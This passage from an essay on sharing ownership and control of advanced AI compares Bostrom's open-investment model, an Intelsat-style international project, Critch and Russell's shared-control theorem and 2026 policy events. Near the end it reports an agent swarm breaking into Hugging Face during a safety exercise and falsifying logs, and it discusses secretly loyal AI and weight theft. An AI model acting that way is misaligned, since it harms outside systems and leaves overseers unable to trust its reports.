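There could be one such company or several. To help a single company get far ahead, the host government could give it tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and waive competition law so that it could buy those competitors. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better. In both, a company could decline to build a system it considered too dangerous, and the government could forbid one that a company wanted to build. A state-run project would have only the government's check.

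Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo. Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded when he wrote, and investors who could not buy into private AI companies could buy shares in their suppliers and backers. The paper is therefore partly a warning against moving away from this model, above all by nationalising AI development.

### The case for property law

Bostrom's first reason is that property law is old and well tested. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Treaties offer less protection, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law and leave the other country with no remedy in American courts. Less formal agreements are weaker still. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war.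 In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense.

Property rights have failed in emergencies too. Many Japanese Americans lost their property when the government interned them during the Second World War, and Congress did not provide reparations until 1988.

The second reason is that wide ownership changes powerful people's incentives. A politician or wealthy family with shares in the developer would lose money if a government seized it. For the same reason, multinational companies in countries with unreliable courts take on prominent local families as co-investors. Rival states could also buy a share of the leader's profits, which would give them slightly less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

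The race model that Bostrom developed with Armstrong and Shulman can be used to estimate how much shared ownership might reduce the risk of disaster. In the two-team race with an enmity of 1, that risk is 83 per cent. If each side owned 20 per cent of the other's developer, the limit that Bostrom suggests for any one country, the winner would keep 0.8 of the prize and the loser would get 0.2. Effective enmity would fall to (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.75, and the risk would fall only to 78 per cent. With stakes of 40 per cent, it would fall to 52 per cent. Both estimates treat the whole prize as money, so they may overstate the benefit.

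Bostrom's third reason is speed, since companies, investors and stock exchanges already exist and private savings would pay for most of the work. He compares this plan with two state-run alternatives. A national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. Democratic control within the country might also be weak, given that Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice president.

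The other alternative is an international laboratory like CERN. It would include more countries, but governments would have to negotiate its terms and fund it. They would also have to protect dangerous secrets among staff from all over the world, which CERN does not have to do. Its members could still run national projects unless they also agreed to ban them. Bostrom concedes that great powers might be more willing to give up their own projects for a joint laboratory than for an American company.

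If several developers can quickly raise money from the whole world's savings, they can race faster, a drawback that Bostrom's paper largely passes over. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 through its stock market listing and related private sales, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that countries buy only shares already in circulation, so that developers receive no new money. That would reduce the problem, but the extra demand would still tend to raise the share price and make the next round of fundraising easier.

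### $500 billion for one country and nothing for another

Suppose an AI company becomes worth $100 trillion, and savers in a country of 50 million people own 0.5 per cent of it. Their shares would be worth $500 billion, or $10,000 per person in that country. A country with no savings would own none of the company, whatever its population.

How much the first country gains depends on when it buys. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a 0.5 per cent stake costs $7.5 billion. If the company later reached $100 trillion without issuing more shares, that stake would grow 67-fold. A country that waited until the company was worth $50 trillion would pay $250 billion for the same stake, which could then only double. The share price rises as investors come to expect large profits, so most of the gain goes to people who already own shares.

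One commenter, who had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that open investment would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had, in the commenter's view, made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that these people had followed the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above a trillion dollars. Some of the money may go to charity anyway, since Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

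Bostrom argues that open investment would still be more equal than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. It would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

An American without savings, however, would get nothing directly from open investment, while an equal division of $100 trillion among Americans would give each of them nearly $290,000. American voters can remove the leaders who sign a deal, so their opinion matters more to the deal's survival than the world's Gini coefficient does. Taxes on the company's profits would help Americans without savings, and Bostrom expects such taxes to go mainly to the host country.

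Bostrom asks what the realistic alternative is for people in the poorest countries, and suggests that charities, religious organisations or governments could buy shares on their behalf. But somebody would have to give these buyers the money. Without it, a country that can't buy shares would get roughly what it would get with no agreement, so it would have no reason to support the plan. The plan could then go ahead only because the country can't block it.

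If growth were fast enough, ownership might hardly matter for basic needs, because one slightly generous owner could provide for everyone. Bostrom still thinks shares would reassure people more than the hope of future charity, because shareholders could watch their holdings grow in the meantime. That seems right, but only for people who have holdings.

### Shares that carry little control

Bostrom wants investors to share control as well as profit, but his example of a share structure shows how easily a company can separate the two. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Everyone could buy class A shares. The other classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, with some class C shares going to the founders. If one share in every thousand were class C and the rest were class A, class C shareholders would own 0.1%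 of the shares but have just over half the votes.

Anthropic's listing used a similar device. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A foreign fund that bought a fifth of the ordinary shares would therefore have about a tenth of the votes and no say in choosing most of the board.

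These arrangements can make a company safer. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, they protect Anthropic from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. Shareholders could not force it to release a dangerous model for quick profits or stop it from releasing one, so a rival government would have to trust the founders and the trustees. The trustees are at least independent of the founders, whereas, according to The Straits Times, SpaceX concentrated power with Elon Musk when it went public earlier in 2026.

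Shares do not guarantee the right to use the company's products. Under an export order like the one of June 2026, a foreign investor could own part of Anthropic and still lose access to its best models. Bostrom expects that fear of such restrictions could lead China to pursue its own AGI projects even if it held American shares and trusted the United States to respect them.

### When the host state wants the company

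As a company grows more valuable, its own government has more reason to take it. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than weapons manufacturers, which protect themselves by placing factories in politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill would spread the gains much more widely within the United States, but partly at the expense of people abroad. Foreign savers with $500 billion in these companies'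 shares would be left with $250 billion.

TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. But smaller public stakes have support from both parties. The US government bought 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and President Trump later said he "should have asked for more" (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies and security vetoes, and that it has already begun for AI.

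Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The constitutional right to compensation helps against outright seizure, but it does not normally protect investors from a tax. Bostrom also suggests placing officials inside the company, because ordinary regulation may be too slow for AGI. This adds to the danger, since those officials would know how to take the company over.

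He therefore adds physical protections. The company could keep some of its data centres and copies of its models abroad. Its American data centres could also be built to run only while enough foreign governments keep sending them coded messages. Any two-thirds of the group could shut these data centres down by withholding their messages, but no single country could.

This could deter a seizure while the host still depends on those data centres. But the host government would first have to accept foreign power over its most important computers, and a government that controls the buildings might find a way to disable the mechanism. Without such a mechanism, foreign shareholders face the commitment problem again, because their rights depend on the strength of the courts and the host's willingness to obey them.

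The protections would be weaker in some other countries. A commenter pointed out that investors in a Chinese developer could not rely as much on property rights or independent courts. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version of the model less likely, though not less desirable.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises a more basic objection to company control. If progress is fast enough, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, because its owners would decide whom the most powerful AI systems obey. Company law was not designed to restrain that kind of power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. Forethought expects that the host government would step in first, and that a project seized in haste would leave out other countries. It would prefer governments to plan a joint project in advance.

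### How Intelsat began

MacAskill takes his model from Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a network alone, but it chose an international one because it wanted a quick success that would win over developing countries, and because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

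Congress created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to represent the United States and manage the system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members paid for the satellites, received a return on their investment and had free access to the technical knowledge.

Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States just over 60 per cent. A limit on the votes of later members ensured that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, certain decisions, such as those on budgets and launches, needed only 8.5 per cent from other members, so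 Europe could no longer block them. Members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gradually ended COMSAT's role as manager. The Soviet Union had set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

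The history shows that a leading country may share a strategic technology if it benefits from doing so. It also shows that moving fast can require concessions. European governments accepted American dominance at first because the interim agreements promised a renegotiation, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk.

AGI could reverse that expectation. If it greatly increased American power, the allies would have less leverage at the renegotiation than at the start. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but by then the most important decisions might already be irreversible. However, the allies start from a stronger position than in 1964, because the United States needs foreign technology to make AI chips, which was not true of satellites.

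### Nine founders and an American majority

The Forethought plan has nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. China, Taiwan, other countries and large companies could buy equity later.

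| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 per cent | Only if they are members |
| Later buyers | 23 per cent | Only if they are countries |

The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a major decision.

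The second condition, agreement among the founders, could be the only check on the United States. If companies and individuals bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, and only the founders were members, the founders' 67 per cent would be the only equity with votes. The United States would hold 78 per cent of that equity, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The allies would need to have the omission corrected before they signed.

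Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless the project permitted it. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants a large lead so that the project can slow down at the most dangerous point, and he accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner. That trade is reasonable if the project does gain a large lead, but bad if rivals steal the technology or speed up too.

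He thinks the United States would join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or close their markets, though he admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today. The threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little under the plan.

### Splitting the keys

Several measures are meant to stop the United States, or anyone else, from seizing the finished system. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The AI's built-in rules would forbid it from being loyal to any single country or person.

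The split weights protect a stored model better than one in use. Once the founders unlock a model, the computers running it need the weights in usable form, and half of those computers would be on American soil. The switches therefore matter more, but MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse them, in the notes to another copy of the plan, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*.

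He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the allies destroyed their chips, the United States would still have its own, so this version would be easier for the United States to accept but would protect the allies less.

### What outsiders would get

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they neither attacked its members nor trained frontier models without permission. They would receive limited access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, promises that the members would respect their sovereignty, and part of the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing. The plan would divide half of this equity equally among countries and the other half in proportion to population.

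If the project is worth $100 trillion and 190 countries with a combined 8.3 billion people qualify, each country gets about $26 billion, plus about $600 for each inhabitant. A country of 50 million people with no savings would own $56 billion, or roughly $1,130 per person, compared with nothing under open global investment. Because the $26 billion share is the same for every country, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive more than $2.6 million per person, while India would receive around $620 per person.

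The two plans differ as follows:

| | Open global investment | International project |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People and states that buy shares, and governments that tax the profits | Investors and every country in good standing |
| Who decides | Directors, holders of special shares and the host government | The United States alone on most matters, and with five other founders on major ones |
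| What the leading country gives up | The option to seize the company or tax it punitively | Sole control of major decisions, and frontier training outside the project |
| What a rival outside would probably do | Keep racing, perhaps while holding shares | Stop only if it trusts the members, and otherwise race or try to steal the technology |

Whether China would stop depends more on trust than on the size of its free share, which would be about 0.9 per cent. In Forethought's example of a contest, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. For a country that values resources by their logarithm, a 40 per cent chance of winning is worth as much as a guaranteed 40 units. The free share would be 87 units, so China should prefer it if the promise were certain. But if a broken promise left China with 1 unit, it should prefer the free share only if it were more than 82 per cent sure that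 the members would keep their word.

If China also bought all the equity on sale, it would hold almost 24 per cent, and the required confidence would fall to about 47 per cent, not counting what it paid for the equity. A larger stake can therefore make up for some distrust. Open global investment allows a stake of similar size and does not require China to stop its own projects, which makes the offer easier to accept but does not end the race.

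China would have good reasons for distrust. The members would decide whether a country was in good standing, and a country that lost that standing would lose both its equity and its AI trade. Even with 24 per cent of the votes, China could not block a major decision by itself. Forethought accepts that outsiders could resort to theft, neglect safety or launch military strikes if they faced the prospect of a world government run by others. It therefore wants to give them large benefits and credible assurances, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

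Forethought defends a coalition of democracies by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more diversity than going from a hundred million to everyone. This may be a good reason to prefer the coalition to a dictatorship, but it doesn't give the people left out a reason to accept the coalition's rule.

### The danger of a single project

Forethought, MacAskill's own organisation, has published some of the strongest criticism of his plan. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Rival developers have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, including secretly making AI systems loyal to one person. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with each other. A single project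 could keep its best systems to itself, which would make a coup easier.

A well-designed project could have rules against all of this, but Forethought argues that a project with enormous power might drop its own rules, whereas competition restrains companies whether or not they like it. MacAskill's plan makes dropping the rules harder by involving nine governments, which is a real improvement on a purely American project. But the United States would remain by far the strongest of the nine, and the others would have given up the frontier projects that might have provided an independent check.

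A single project would clearly reduce racing among Western companies, but its effect on China is much less certain. Combining all Western computing power might create a lead long enough to allow a pause, but China might combine its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the model. Forethought thinks stronger security and stronger attempts at theft could roughly cancel out. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with many member states could stop the technology from spreading at all, and thought this alone might make such a project undesirable.

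MacAskill still tentatively favoured an international project in January 2026, but his notes say he has grown more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly modest effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what its developers intend. Both changes weaken the case for taking such a risk with concentrated power.

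Bostrom's version with a single company has much the same weakness, since it would let one developer absorb its competitors with government help. His version with several companies avoids this weakness but keeps the commercial race. It could include the best part of MacAskill's plan, free shares for cooperating countries, because these do not require a single project. Governments could ask each frontier developer to set aside a tenth of its equity for those countries. Existing shareholders would resist, and the countries would still have little control, but those without savings would at least own some shares.

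## One AI system serving parties who disagree

A vote in a joint project protects a country only from decisions it has enough votes to block. Rivals could instead own one AI system together and agree beforehand on its policy, meaning what it will do in every situation it might face. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proposed this as a way to avoid a race. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved what form such a policy must take if no other policy could make one party better off without making another worse off.

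When the owners hold different beliefs, the policy has to favour whichever owner turns out to predict events better. Each owner likes this at the start because it trusts its own predictions. But one owner can end up with almost nothing, so the agreement will probably last only if it also guarantees each owner a minimum.

### Why rivals might share a system

Critch considers two nations that could deploy a very powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on how it should treat their conflicting wishes, each will build its own and the race will go on. So the joint system will be built only if each nation expects more from it than from a separate one.

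Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, include shared control among the objectives of a research agenda on preventing human extinction. They expect that designing systems that can take in the beliefs and values of several users would somewhat ease the pressure to race. Shared control could also prevent some reckless choices. If each of two governments would risk a global disaster for its own political aims but not for the other's, a system that needed the approval of both governments would take neither risk.

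Sharing control also creates dangers. Companies that run a system together might collude against the public, which antitrust law exists to prevent, and a failure at one partner could bring down the others. It is also unclear who should be able to shut the system down. If any partner can do so alone, it can threaten a society that depends on the system. If everyone must consent, the partner the system favours can refuse and keep it running. Critch and Krueger think the right rule may vary from system to system.

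### Fixed weights for parties who share the same beliefs

Let U₁ and U₂ measure how much each of two parties values an outcome. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a system serving both must maximise the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The conditions are that the parties and the system all maximise expected utility, that the system prefers whatever both parties prefer, and that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

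The weights determine how far the system will sacrifice one party's aims for the other's. Harsanyi's result does not specify them, so the parties would still have to bargain over them, perhaps using Nash's solution.

The condition about shared beliefs is a serious limitation. Two governments considering a joint AI system may well disagree about how dangerous the technology is, how soon it will arrive and whether the other side is cheating.

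### A bet that both sides prefer to an even split

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

An even split is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob, so they both prefer the bet to the even split.

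A robot with fixed weights can't offer this deal, which lets both Alice and Bob expect 27. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and an even split always scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake whenever r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob whenever r is below 1/3, and otherwise splits it, whatever the colour. At exactly 2/3 it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could let the colour decide, but Bob would still never get more than half. Likewise, Alice would never get more than half at exactly 1/3.

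### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell's theorem covers a system that makes a series of decisions and remembers everything it has observed and done. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights, adding up to 1, such that the system's choice at every step maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) · E₁(α; h) + w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)) · E₂(α; h).

The symbols have the following meanings:

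- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which the parties negotiate.
- o is everything the system has observed so far, a is the list of actions it has already taken, and h is the two together.
- P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability that the first party's original beliefs gave to those observations, assuming the system took those actions. The "do" means that the actions count as the system's own choices and not as evidence about the world.
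- α is the choice the system is now considering, which may be random.
- E₁(α; h) is the utility the first party should expect from that choice, going by its own beliefs after it has taken the observations into account.
- P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party.

In effect, each party's current weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they don't affect the choice and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

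Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while an even split scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If they had been only 60 per cent sure of their predictions, giving her everything would have scored 0.3 × 30 = 9 and the robot would have split the cake, because the disagreement would have been too small to make up for the second half being worth less than the first.

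The proof combines the two parties' beliefs and utilities into a single imaginary gamble. A hidden coin picks the first party with probability w₁ or the second with probability w₂. The world then works as the chosen party believes, and only that party's utility counts. The system can't see which party was picked, but its observations are evidence about it. A policy that is optimal for this gamble is Pareto-optimal for the two real parties, and the shifting weights are the system's changing probabilities for which party the coin picked.

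### What happens to the loser

Alice's and Bob's expectations add up to 54, but if the robot gives one of them the whole cake, it delivers a total of only 30. An even split would deliver 40. When they agree to the bet, it is already certain that one of them will get nothing, and each is 90 per cent sure it will be the other.

A long series of small disagreements can have the same result. Suppose two governments start with equal weights, and ten times in a row something happens that the first considered 60 per cent likely and the second 40 per cent likely. The first government's weight is then about 58 times the second's. If each government's utility is the logarithm of its resources, resources are divided in proportion to weight, and the second government gets 1.7 per cent. If returns diminish faster, with utility equal to −1/resources, it gets about 12 per cent. If utility is linear in resources,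 it gets nothing after the first of the ten events.

Critch and Russell hope that such contracts will make negotiations easier, provided the parties stay willing to honour them after the bets are settled. This is the commitment problem again, since a government that has lost its influence over the joint system could withdraw its engineers or attack the data centres. Its successors might also say they never made the bet.

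The loser's temptation to break the deal depends on what the bet was about. In Fearon's dispute over $100, no fixed split can satisfy two states that are both certain of winning a war worth $80 to the victor. But they could agree to a test of strength short of war, with $90 for the stronger side and $10 for the weaker, because each expects to get the $90. If the test is conclusive, the loser learns that it would lose a war, so it has good reason to take the $10. Bob, by contrast, can't learn from the colour of a cake whether he could take it by force.

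The most useful bets for rivals in AI would therefore be about their relative capabilities. Settling these bets would require a test that neither side could rig, which would be difficult to design. More generally, a party could gain power by causing the events it had predicted or by feeding the system false data. Critch and Russell leave for later work the case where the parties can still influence the system after its creation.

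### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Even if both parties keep their word, it is doubtful that their agreement shows the deal is good. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life and welcomes this. The other values that way of life and expects it to survive. Mongin argues that this "spurious unanimity" gives an international organisation no reason either to pay for the bridge or to refuse. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives an example closer to an AI race, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

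The cake bet has the same structure, since Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) offers a test for such cases. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and would still prefer it under some single belief that they all shared. Alice prefers the bet to an even split only if she believes the chance of a red cake is above 2/3, while Bob prefers it only if he believes the chance is below 1/3. No single belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the test.

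The test still allows people with different beliefs to share risks. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, an entrepreneur thinks her company has a 90 per cent chance of making a $10 million profit, but won't risk the $1 million it needs. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30 per cent provides the money in return for half of the profit, and expects to gain $0.8 million. He would like the deal even more if he shared her optimism, so it does not depend on their disagreement. By the same reasoning, two governments could have a joint AI system compensate whichever of them lost more jobs to automation, even if they disagreed about which one would lose more.

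The result also depends on what the deal is compared with. The $90 and $10 deal fails the test against an even split of the $100, but it passes against war. If both states thought their chances were even, each would expect $50 from the deal and $30 from fighting. A joint system that settles bets could likewise be better than a race, even if a joint system without bets would be better than both. For rivals who are too optimistic to accept any fixed division, the bet may make a deal possible.

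Before betting, the parties should find out how much of their disagreement would remain after they exchange evidence. Critch and Russell assume that this exchange has already happened and that each party knows exactly what the other believes. Critch and Krueger suggest using a trusted mediator. With a mediator's help, two AI teams that each expect to win a race might come to agree on who is ahead, then merge on terms that give the likely winner slightly more influence. Critch and Krueger cite a theoretical result that two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions can nearly agree after exchanging a limited number of messages. Governments would find this harder because their most important evidence is often secret.

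### What a guaranteed minimum costs

Critch requires only that each party expect, beforehand, to do at least as well as it would with no agreement. This does not protect the loser, as when Bob expected 27 and got nothing. A stronger guarantee would give each party a minimum share however events turn out.

The table shows how such a floor affects the cake bet, assuming that utility rises evenly between the values Critch and Russell give for no cake, half a cake and a whole cake.

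| Minimum share | What each expects beforehand | What the loser gets | What both get in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| A tenth | 25.6 | 4 | 32 |
| A quarter | 23.5 | 10 | 35 |
| Half | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A floor of a quarter reduces the gain each party expects from betting by 3.5 units, or half, so the policy is no longer Pareto-optimal in the theorem's sense. But that loss is based on two forecasts that can't both be right. The total the parties actually receive goes up, because the floor moves cake from someone who has plenty to someone who has little.

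A floor that is too high can prevent a deal. In the dispute over $100, each state insists on more than $80 if it proves to be the stronger, so guaranteeing the weaker side $20 or more would lead them back to war. The floor must also be at least as high as what the loser could get by breaking the agreement. Between these limits, a higher floor seems better, since the losing government must defend the result to people who never shared its confidence.

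### Negotiated rules instead of summed preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to adding up preferences at all. People often can't rank options that involve very different values, so they may have no utility function to add up. Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's requires a moral judgement, not just mathematics. A single system that tried to satisfy all of humanity's preferences would face an impossible planning problem and concentrate enormous power. No developer has an incentive to make such a system impartial.

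The point about comparing satisfaction is weaker against a deal between two rivals, because their weights can simply reflect what each bargained for. The lack of a utility function is a bigger problem, because a government contains factions with conflicting aims and may be replaced every few years. A government would also have reasons to lie. Critch notes that a party could exaggerate how well it would do alone to get a higher weight, or misstate its beliefs to make the system's decisions seem more important to it.

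Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate norms for each role AI plays. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant would serve its user without harming others. These norms can protect a minority. If most users would enjoy AI-generated copies of copyrighted stories, a system that added up everyone's preferences might produce them, while a negotiated norm could give the copyright holders a veto.

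Two rival governments could agree on a rule that no AI system may interfere with either side's nuclear command, even if they agreed on nothing else. A breach of that rule would also be easier to recognise than a slightly wrong weight on one side's interests. Rules are cruder than an optimal policy and will miss some gains, but that loss may be small if nobody can write down the optimal policy.

The proposal is less convincing for the systems that rivals would race to build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind many AI systems with different owners. They point out that if a system has little effect on outsiders, failing to agree on norms only means that everyone misses the gains from cooperation. If it could seriously harm outsiders, they accept that disagreement could end in destructive conflict, and they hope the parties will at least settle on minimal safety standards. A government whose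 system was strong enough to overpower the others could ignore the norms, so rivals would still need shared control over such systems.

### How well current AI serves several people

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 AI models on tasks for several users with different interests. It describes the general problem as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities within strict limits on whose orders take precedence and who may see what. The tests supply the weights and limits in advance, so they measure how well a model follows an agreed policy, not whether it could help rivals agree on one.

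In one task, a model receives conflicting instructions from people of different rank, such as a chief executive who halts a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94 per cent of the time when the requests were compatible and 87 per cent when they conflicted. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent.

Confidentiality also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting restricted information fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, after repeated requests and attempts at deception. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 overall, but only 60 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. The open-weight GLM-5.3 was the best model at arranging meetings, but it still failed a fifth of the time.

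The tests used office tasks with simulated users, and stronger models had come out by December 2026. But rivals sharing a powerful system would need it to be far more reliable, because each would be looking for ways to extract the other's secrets. Yang and colleagues say part of the problem is that developers train most models to satisfy one user at a time, and that the interfaces in the tests put all users' requests through a single role. They recommend enforcing permissions outside the model instead of relying on written instructions to it.

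Many companies are building agents that act for one side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes services that dispute bills by phone or negotiate with suppliers on a customer's behalf, and argues that an agent must stay loyal to its client while talking to someone else. When two agents with different clients disagree, nobody has authority over both. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such agents, therefore lets the clients settle a dispute by agreeing, applying a policy they accepted earlier, or going to an arbiter they both recognise. Governments with separate AI systems would need similar arrangements, and they would find it easier to choose an arbiter before they knew which of them it was likely to favour.

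## What governments, companies and the public would accept in 2026

Plans for shared ownership and joint control depend on rivals giving something up to reach a deal. Between September and December 2026, the American and Chinese governments and the leading American AI companies showed how much they were willing to give up. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Both rejected a slowdown, mainly because it might weaken their position. China is behind, and none of the main proposals offered it a share of the gains in return for restraint, so nobody knows yet whether such an offer would work.

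### From a call for pacing to "minimum guardrails"

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that a swarm of agents built with OpenAI's models had attacked targets unrelated to their task. The American broadcaster VOA says that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

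An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed about pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

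President Trump disagreed. He called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Ten days later he received President Xi Jinping in Washington. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports.

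On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

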